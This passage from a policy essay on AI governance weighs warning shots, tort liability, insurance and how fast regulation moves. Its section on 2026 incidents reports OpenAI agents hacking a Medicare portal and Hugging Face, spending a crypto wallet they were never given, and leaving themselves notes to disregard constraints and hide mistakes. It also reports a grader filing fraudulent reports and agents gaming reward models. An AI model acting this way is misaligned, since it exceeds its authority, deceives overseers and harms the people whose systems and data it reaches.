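Finally, the model assumes the ratio stays fixed at ten to one. That is too pessimistic if today's systems are too weak to cause an unrecoverable failure, because every failure before systems become that capable is a warning. It is too optimistic if more capable systems make fewer visible mistakes just as they become able to make a fatal one.

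### The incidents of 2026

Several failures involving AI agents in 2026 allow a first check on these assumptions. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software and websites. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and used it as a message board. OpenAI had not yet reported this, and it responded with a framework for disclosing such cases.

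*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under that framework. On 27 occasions during training, a version of OpenAI's Astra model left itself notes with instructions to disregard its normal constraints and not to be subservient to people. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left itself notes about concealing mistakes, including an instruction to be transparent only if asked. Other agents exchanged messages through an internal software repository and acted on what they read there. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can keep a case private, and the company noted that the industry has no common standard for disclosure.

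By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One agent found a way round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned several times whether this was ethical, then carried on. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it on 26 June, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

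OpenAI learned from these cases that its training had weaknesses. In the hospital case, a second AI model graded the agent's work and did not consistently mark the unauthorised access as a problem. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks a similar weakness may explain the Hugging Face hack. If the scoring program misses the cheating, the agent still gets its reward, and training makes the cheating more likely. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. These changes address causes that could matter for much more powerful systems. But the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, involved one of the automated graders, which tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

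#### The Medicare portal

The best evidence of how a government handles such a warning comes from Australia. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

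| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
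| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told Services Australia four weeks later, through an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access. If the agent had kept its access, it would have had about three months before the officials responsible for national cyber security learned of the breach.

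Australian officials were also slow to recognise what they had received. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that they did not suit this kind of novel incident. Because officials were unsure whether the incident was new, they did not consider its wider implications early on. The warning-shot model leaves out this kind of failure, in which people receive a warning but do not understand what it means.

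After that the response was quick. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for how it responded. The same week, the government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls during development as well as deployment, manage serious risks and report misaligned behaviour quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to create a "failure to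 prevent" offence for a developer that takes no reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

None of this was law by the start of December. The government planned to legislate in 2027 and had not said how large the penalties would be. It was unclear whether the breach had broken any existing Australian law.

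#### How good a warning was it?

Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, yet the government promised a regulator within two months of learning about it. By contrast, Congress passed the 1938 drug law only after more than a hundred people had died. On this evidence, it may be too pessimistic to assume that governments act on only one warning in five. But Australia's promise is not yet an effective rule, and Australia is one country, far from where OpenAI trains its models. The 19 published cases also do not amount to 19 separate warnings, because they all come from one company, most come from the same two months, and several probably share a cause.

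The incidents seem relevant to loss of control. The Medicare agent pursued its assigned task by means that nobody had authorised, as Bostrom's calculating machine does on a vastly larger scale. The notes about concealing mistakes are an early form of the deception that researchers fear in more powerful systems. Preventing these failures should teach developers something about preventing worse ones. It would teach developers and governments much less about preventing a terrorist from using AI to engineer a pandemic, or a dictator from using it to stay in power for ever.

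The same events give some support to the claim that rules set in advance could lower the risk. Before any of OpenAI's models broke into anything, a regulator could have required the company to keep them off the live internet during training, since that precaution requires no knowledge of the flaws in Medicare's software. But the rule would have had to apply inside the company. The agent was internal, so a licence requirement for public release would not have covered it, much as the 1938 law did not cover the thalidomide that doctors were handing out before it went on sale.

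### If capabilities grow gradually

Some people expect AI failures to grow with AI capabilities. If capabilities improve gradually, systems should cause thousands of dollars of damage before they can cause billions, and kill a few people before they can kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues, who are pessimistic about AI, also see its development as a continuing process with increasing risks. They say the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky instead expects human-level AI to emerge suddenly and be an immediate threat.

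Gradual growth would help a good deal. Suppose that five recoverable failures happen before any system is capable of an unrecoverable one, and that governments heed one failure in five. The chance that they ignore all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. If they do, the original odds apply, and the unrecoverable failure comes first one time in three. The overall chance that it comes first therefore falls from 33 per cent to about 11 per cent.

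However, steady progress in ability need not mean a steady increase in harm. The Medicare agent failed against one government body and then succeeded against another with the same abilities, because the second had a weakness it could exploit. Control over an AI system may have a similar threshold. Engineers can shut down a system that is slightly worse than they are at keeping control of the computers it runs on, but perhaps not one that is slightly better. Early warnings are also much less useful if the rules they prompt do not work on later systems. Gradual progress is the best reason to expect useful warnings, but it does not guarantee a warning that resembles the first unrecoverable failure.

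### Wildavsky on trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning from mistakes decades before the current debate. *Searching for Safety* (1988) criticizes "trial without error", Wildavsky's term for the demand that people know a new thing is harmless before they try it. Wildavsky argued that anyone who had to know how every action would turn out could not act at all. A society that tries fewer things makes fewer mistakes and so learns less from them, and it also keeps old hazards that new products might have reduced.

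In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another. The people who now face it may have no experience of it, and the people it used to threaten may become more vulnerable if conditions change.

The Australian case gives this argument some support. Officials learned that their procedures did not suit a misbehaving AI agent only because one had misbehaved, and it did little harm. Restricting AI also has drawbacks. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before others do. A rule that delayed the best models could leave those weaknesses open for longer.

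Wildavsky's method depends on people surviving their errors, though, so it cannot apply to an existential failure. His criticism is also aimed at demands for certainty, so it applies to versions of the precautionary principle that make them. A regulator that asked developers to keep risk below a stated level would still allow many trials, and could insist that they take place where errors are survivable. If OpenAI had tested its agent on a copy of the Medicare portal in a closed network, it could have learned, without putting anyone's data at risk, that the agent would break in. Some failures may appear only outside closed tests. Even so, Wildavsky's argument is a better reason to make trials recoverable than to wait for a disaster before regulating.

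### Could preventing small failures make a later one worse?

Cappelen and colleagues describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip but not save her. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would only fall from higher up. They think AI safety measures may be like the chalk, and set out an argument with four premises:

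1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you should not take it.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The conclusion of their argument is that people should not provide AI safety measures at all. They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. They do not extend it to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make the instruments more dangerous later.

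The warning-shot model shows when they could be right. If recoverable failures are ten times as frequent as unrecoverable ones, and governments heed one in five recoverable failures, the chance that an unrecoverable failure comes before an effective rule is 1/3. A safety measure that prevented half of the recoverable failures and none of the unrecoverable ones would cut the ratio to five to one and raise that chance to 1/2. A measure that prevented half of both kinds would leave the chance at 1/3 and give everyone more time. The backfire argument is therefore strongest against fixes that hide or suppress small failures without addressing the cause of large ones.

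The assumption that a failure is certain also needs defending. Cappelen and colleagues are right if every new system carries at least some fixed risk, because the chance of at least one failure then approaches certainty as the number of systems grows. But if the risk falls fast enough, for example by halving with each release, failure may never come. They doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety takes very fine control, whereas almost any misuse of great power does damage. They compare the task to hitting an ever smaller bullseye. These reasons do not show that failure is certain.

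A larger first failure might also teach more, as a climber with a broken ankle may think harder than one with a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that there is a limit to how fast human organisations can apply lessons. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks the first severe failure would make people give up climbing altogether, while a mild one would not.

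A more direct reply comes from their own example, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. They agree that you should save it, even though the first attack will then be on the town, because losing the village would not protect anyone else. Letting a small disaster happen makes sense only if it would prevent a larger one. If governments heed one failure in five, the other four would kill people without leading to an effective rule.

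Even if the argument is sound, it does not support waiting for harm before regulating. The chalk stands for measures that let developers go on to build more powerful systems. Bans on some AI research or restrictions on hardware would instead keep the climber on the ground, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that their reasoning could lead to such measures. Governments can also learn from failures that hurt nobody. During training, OpenAI found 27 cases of a model telling itself to ignore its constraints, and a duty to report such findings would give regulators a warning that did not require 10,000 deaths.

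## Why liability deters the largest harms least

A government that does not know which precautions AI developers should take could leave the choice to them and make them pay for any harm they cause. Developers would pay only after the harm, but expecting to pay gives them a reason to prevent it.

The relevant law is mainly tort law, which lets people sue for most wrongs other than a broken contract. The ordinary rule is negligence, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply the purest form of strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals, and they rarely add to the list.

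Negligence law already covers AI developers. Suppose researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says the company could be liable under existing law, even though it never released the model.

### Shavell's four factors

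In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that a society's balance between lawsuits and safety rules should depend on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, relies heavily on this point in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. Liability leaves the companies, which have most of the expertise, to work out how to make a model safe. But Weil says that even the leading laboratories do not yet know how to build safe systems. Unlike a restaurant owner, who knows what a sprinkler does, an AI developer may have to guess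 which precaution would work, though its guess should still be better than a regulator's.

AI harms are less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a restaurant fire is. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Several companies may have contributed to the system, and some harms, such as interference in an election, injure nobody in a way that a court would recognise. The agency that runs Australia's Medicare learned of the 2026 breach only because OpenAI reported it. The lower chance of a lawsuit favours regulation, though courts can adapt. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that American judges have often relaxed the rules on proving causation when the usual ones would have left a whole class of victims without redress, as with cancers caused by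 asbestos.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, as in the restaurant example. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, since a government would have only a handful of large developers to inspect. Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle before a court has clarified the law.

Ability to pay matters most here because its importance grows with the size of the harm. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for a data breach or a few deaths, but not for a pandemic. Shavell concludes that lawsuits are appropriate for typical accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation as well.

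### When a developer cannot pay for the harm

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. This person can lose at most $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are.

Shavell's model makes this precise. Let x be what an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that care, L the loss if one happens, and y the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss:

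x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, an injurer rich enough to pay for everything would minimise the same sum. But an injurer whose assets are smaller than L can lose only y. If it cares only about its average return, it minimises

x + p(x) × y

A developer can't pay more than its assets in damages, so once a possible loss exceeds them, making the loss larger doesn't give the developer any more financial reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer's assets are a hundredth of the possible loss. Society would want it to keep spending on safety until the last dollar prevented only one dollar of expected harm. The developer will stop when the last dollar prevents $100 of expected harm, because it would have paid only one of those dollars.

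Negligence deters these injurers better than strict liability does. An injurer that takes reasonable care escapes liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only lowers the chance of having to pay. Shavell proves that negligence can lead an injurer to take the socially best level of care even when its assets are smaller than the possible loss. If its assets are very small, though, neither rule gives it enough reason to be careful.

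#### A worked example

Suppose an AI model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, and its developer has assets of $1 trillion. A $15 billion precaution would cut the chance to 1 per cent. This would reduce the expected harm by $1 trillion, about 67 times the precaution's cost.

| | Strict liability, developer can pay in full | Strict liability, assets of $1 trillion | Negligence, assets of $1 trillion |
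|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | $2 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected payment with the precaution | $1 trillion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Saving from the precaution | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Does the developer spend $15 billion? | Yes | No | Yes |

Under strict liability, taking the precaution cuts the chance that a developer with $1 trillion loses everything from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This reduces its expected liability by $10 billion, less than the precaution's $15 billion cost, so it declines. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole $20 billion of expected liability, so the developer takes it. The developer would take this precaution under strict liability only if its assets exceeded $1.5 trillion, and under negligence only if they exceeded $750 billion. If the precaution cost $25 billion, the developer would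 refuse it under either rule, although society would still gain about $975 billion.

These results assume that the developer knows the probabilities and cares only about its average financial return. They also assume that victims always sue, that the developer has no insurance, and that a court would treat this precaution as reasonable care. The court does not have to be very reliable, though. If a developer that took the precaution still had a chance q of losing the case, the precaution would save it $20 billion − q × $10 billion, which exceeds $15 billion as long as q is below one half.

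#### Whether to release the model at all

A drawback of negligence, not shown in the table, is that after taking the precaution the developer still imposes a 1 per cent chance of $100 trillion of harm, an average of $1 trillion, and expects to pay none of it. It would therefore release the model for any profit above $15 billion. Strict liability is meant to prevent this by making the injurer pay for the remaining risk, but it would hardly change the incentives of a developer with only $1 trillion in assets.

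A court could close the gap by deciding that releasing such a model was itself negligent, but Weil doubts that courts would do this. Weil (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Liability* that after a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil therefore favours strict liability for the most advanced models. Ramakrishnan replies that social custom permits ordinary driving but not the release of a potentially dangerous AI system. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

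The drug case seems the closer comparison, but courts still have little experience with frontier models. Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability would leave a company's own lawyers with a much weaker argument for better testing. Under negligence, they can tell the chief executive that better testing might save the company from ruin.

### When no court would survive

If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages. The developer's expected payment would be zero under any liability rule, so the $15 billion precaution would save it nothing. The same would be true if AI led to a permanent dictatorship that controlled the courts.

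Some catastrophes might stop the courts from functioning. In the example, negligence law gives the developer enough reason to take the precaution only if the developer thinks the chance of a working court afterwards is more than 75 per cent. Below that, its expected liability is less than $15 billion. Expected liability rises with the size of the harm until the harm equals the developer's assets, then stays level, and disappears when the harm is large enough to destroy the legal system.

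#### Would developers take care to save themselves?

Weil argues that the risk of dying themselves doesn't make developers careful enough, because they count their own deaths but not everyone else's. In AXRP's interview, Weil imagines a company with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which makes 8 billion lives worth $80 quadrillion. The gamble costs the world an average of $80 billion, more than the average profit of $50 billion. A founder who valued their own life at $100 billion would count the risk of dying as a cost of only $100,000.

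The same reasoning applies to the $15 billion precaution, which cuts the risk by one percentage point. If the people running the company thought only of their own survival, they would have to value their lives at $1.5 trillion in total for it to be worth buying. Most people also care about their families and about strangers, so this calculation overstates the problem. But the wish to survive still gives them much less reason to buy the precaution than responsibility for everyone else would.

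Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, pointed out that many people put the chance of catastrophe from AI in general above 10 per cent. Anyone who believed that about their own model would have a strong selfish reason to stop. Developers who carry on probably think the risk is much lower, so the threat of a lawsuit will not deter them either. Others may expect a rival to build the same system anyway, in which case stopping would not save their lives. Some existential catastrophes would not kill the people who caused them. The founders of a permanent dictatorship would expect to gain from it, and the owners of AI companies might stay rich while everyone else gradually lost influence.

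### How liability can make developers less careful

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can also do harm by discouraging companies from testing their products for dangers. Testing creates records that victims can use to prove what caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk. Knowledge of the risk can also expose the company to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation when the defendant's conduct was especially bad. A company that never tests has fewer records to hand over. Lawyers know this pattern from cases about toxic substances.

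The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company may have logs showing that a hacker used it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run it privately and victims will find it harder to prove which model was involved. The riskier form of release may therefore bring fewer lawsuits. Strict liability does not offset this, but negligence law partly does, because a court might find the decision to publish the weights unreasonable.

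Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks. It is unclear how strong the effect is. Testing can also help a company in court. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself after using ChatGPT. When his family sued OpenAI and accused it of rushing the product to market, the company cited its testing as evidence of reasonable care. OpenAI also chose to disclose its agents' misbehaviour in 2026, although liability alone gave it little reason to do so and some of the cases could help people sue it.

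Liability can also encourage a company to gamble after a disaster. Suppose a developer has $1 trillion and expects to lose a lawsuit for $2 trillion. If it does nothing, its owners will lose everything. If it rushes out a new model with a one in ten chance of earning $3 trillion, they have a one in ten chance of keeping $2 trillion after paying the victims. A second disaster would cost them nothing more. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. A recoverable AI disaster could lead to a worse one in this way, particularly if the company was already racing its rivals.

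Legislatures could reduce these effects. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate harms or hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors if a catastrophe follows. Personal liability would give directors something to lose even when the company is already insolvent. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks beforehand, under independent supervision. In 2024, Ramakrishnan had written that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

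### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter an existential catastrophe, and argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes collecting damages earlier. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

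In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The manipulation shows that the system will deceive people to achieve its goal. A court would make the developer compensate the patients and also pay for the risk it took by releasing such a system, based on the estimated chance that the release would have led to something far worse.

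The Medicare breach is a real case of roughly this kind. A court applying Weil's proposal would have to decide how much worse an outcome OpenAI should have foreseen as possible when it chose to run the agent without the usual safeguards.

The proposal can work without a long series of accidents, because developers who expect a near miss to be very expensive will try to prevent it, and ideally none will happen. But near misses must be much more likely than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could pay or insure. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

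In the worked example, a developer that could pay $1 trillion would need 100 expected near misses for each $100 trillion catastrophe. For extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, it would need 80,000, or 8 million if it could pay only the roughly $10 billion that Weil says insurance policies now cover. These figures count only people alive today, and they would be higher if they included future generations, as Bostrom's definition of existential risk does.

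Near misses may also be least likely with the most dangerous systems. A model that understood its situation might behave well until it could escape human control, as Weil acknowledges. The threat of punitive damages might even lead developers to prevent small failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would base the damages largely on how far preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That would help if courts could measure the connection, but they would have little evidence about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

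American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed ordinary compensation. Weil told AXRP that judges were unlikely to drop these requirements on their own, though a state legislature could remove the need to prove recklessness.

### When people disagree about the risk

Weil (2024) also argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability works even if people cannot agree on how dangerous AI is, because developers pay according to the harm that actually occurs. A legislature, by contrast, needs some agreement that the danger justifies the cost before it passes a strict safety rule. For this reason, Weil rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

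The argument for liability is convincing for ordinary harms. If AI agents steal people's identities, the victims can show what they lost, and it does not matter what anyone predicted. Developers pay nothing if the agents turn out to be harmless, so someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated should have little objection to liability.

But after an extinction, nobody would be left to assess the damage or hold the developer liable. Under Weil's proposal, a jury would have to estimate the probability of extinction after a near miss, and experts would disagree in court just as they do now. Suppose a developer's model was certain to cause one near miss, and extinction is again valued at $80 quadrillion. If the jury put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, the punitive damages would be $80 million. At one in a million they would be $80 billion, and at one in a thousand $80 trillion.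 The developer might treat $80 million as a minor expense, while no company could pay $80 trillion.

Weil replies that juries' estimates need not be accurate as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, and that the way a system failed would give juries some evidence. A regulator has a harder task because it must judge both how large a risk is and what to do about it. That is a good argument against detailed technical rules. But some precautions, such as keeping models off the live internet during training, do not depend on the precise estimate of the chance of extinction that determines the size of Weil's punitive damages.

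### Compulsory insurance

Liability has little effect on a developer that is confident its model is safe, because such a developer does not expect to lose a lawsuit. Weil would therefore require developers to buy insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to accept the risk. The insurer would charge more for a dangerous model or refuse to cover it.

In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads a company to take the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful it is and set the price accordingly. If they cannot, the company takes no care at all, because the insurer pays for the harm and the premium is the same however careful the company is. Shavell's example is a utility whose insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its nuclear plant operators. An AI insurer would have to rely on tests of models, and Weil acknowledges that these still need to improve.

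The potential losses are also too large to insure fully. Insuring against a 2 per cent chance of a $100 trillion loss would cost at least $2 trillion each time, twice the developer's assets, and no insurer could pay the claim, so requiring full cover would amount to a ban. Cover of $10 billion would cost about $200 million, and the $15 billion precaution would reduce that premium by only $100 million. For extinction, the premium could be zero, because no insurer would ever have to pay. The insurer would still worry about punitive damages for near misses, so insurance against existential risk depends on near misses as much as the rest of Weil's proposal does.

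The United States has already faced the problem of uninsurable harm with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage a reactor could do. The country also relies on safety rules, which apply before an accident, to limit that damage.

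Insurers have so far been moving away from AI. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Without liability, companies have little to insure against, and legislators have not pushed hard to impose it. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) points out that California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to report risks and safeguards but does not focus on making them pay for harm.

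If insurers did return, someone would still have to decide how much cover each model needed. Weil suggests that a regulator do this before release by estimating the worst harm the model could cause. The developer could then release the model if an insurer offered that cover at a price it could afford. This would be regulation in advance, since the regulator would have to assess the risk before anyone had been hurt. If near misses proved unlikely, Weil would consider going further and requiring AI models to be approved, as the FDA approves drugs.

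## Whether ordinary regulation can keep pace with AI

In most countries, the government would need a new law to require approval of AI models before release or to make developers insure them, and passing one usually takes years. Technology changes faster than the law that governs it, which scholars call the pacing problem. Sometimes the harm arrives while legislators are still debating, or they finish in time but the law fits an earlier version of the technology.

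Acting earlier has its own difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time its effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of an early British royal commission that thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

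Two of the governors who questioned Musk in 2017 each raised one half of Collingridge's dilemma. Ducey worried about acting in ignorance, and Hickenlooper worried about acting once an industry had something to lose. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. Correcting an existential failure would be impossible, not just expensive, so the dilemma is worse than the one Collingridge had in mind.

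### How long the EU took

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to regulate AI in advance. These are the main dates for its rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier AI.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | 32 |
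| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties with fines | 63 |

The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators added one after ChatGPT showed that a single model could do thousands of different tasks. In this case the delay helped, because if parliament had passed the Act in 2022, it would have had to start amending it almost at once. But it took more than five years to go from the proposal to duties the Commission could enforce, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

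### How fast the models are improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with as much progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and they found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

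The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3, measured against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz adds that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

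The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, such as those a program can grade, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the same warning about its own results, which show an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

If the doubled pace lasted for the 63 months the EU took to go from proposal to enforcement, models would improve as much as they would have in 126 months at the old pace. With a factor of 1.1 the figure would be 69 months, and with 2.9 it would be 183. To allow only 63 months' worth of progress at the old pace, a legislature would have to finish the same process in under 32 months, which is about how long the EU took just to agree on the main terms. This assumes that the pace stops rising, but METR's main worry is that AI's help with research could compound.

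### Twenty-seven days in Washington

Governments can also move quickly. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order that would allow new models to be released only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). President Trump signed an order 27 days later, on 2 June.

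President Trump changed his approach to AI without a disaster to prompt him. His administration had rescinded President Biden's AI order on its first day in office. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* traces the change to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company withheld from the public over safety concerns, and to the arrival of other models that could also find software flaws extraordinarily fast. The change gives reason to hope that governments can respond to a dangerous ability before somebody uses it.

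The order Trump signed was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, opens by crediting America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

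Even this order for voluntary review nearly failed. The White House called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing, though the leaked draft expressly ruled licensing out. Trump signed an order in June, but it was not immediately clear how far it differed from the one he had refused to sign (Associated Press, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026).

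The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what they had written or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that by October outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. Conner's title describes the framework as a "de facto" licensing system, roughly what Sacks had warned of.

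The United States needed 27 days for an order and another 60 for a secret framework, while the EU needed 63 months for a public law that binds companies in 27 countries. The American response was probably quick because it was weak. It needed no votes in Congress and imposed no duty on the industry, and a later president could cancel it in a day. Frazier and Rozenshtein think such improvisation would go badly in a real emergency. They expect that a White House under immense pressure would overreach if someone released a model that found and exploited unknown flaws on a large scale. They would rather have Congress settle the rules while there is time to debate them.

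### AI as a normal technology

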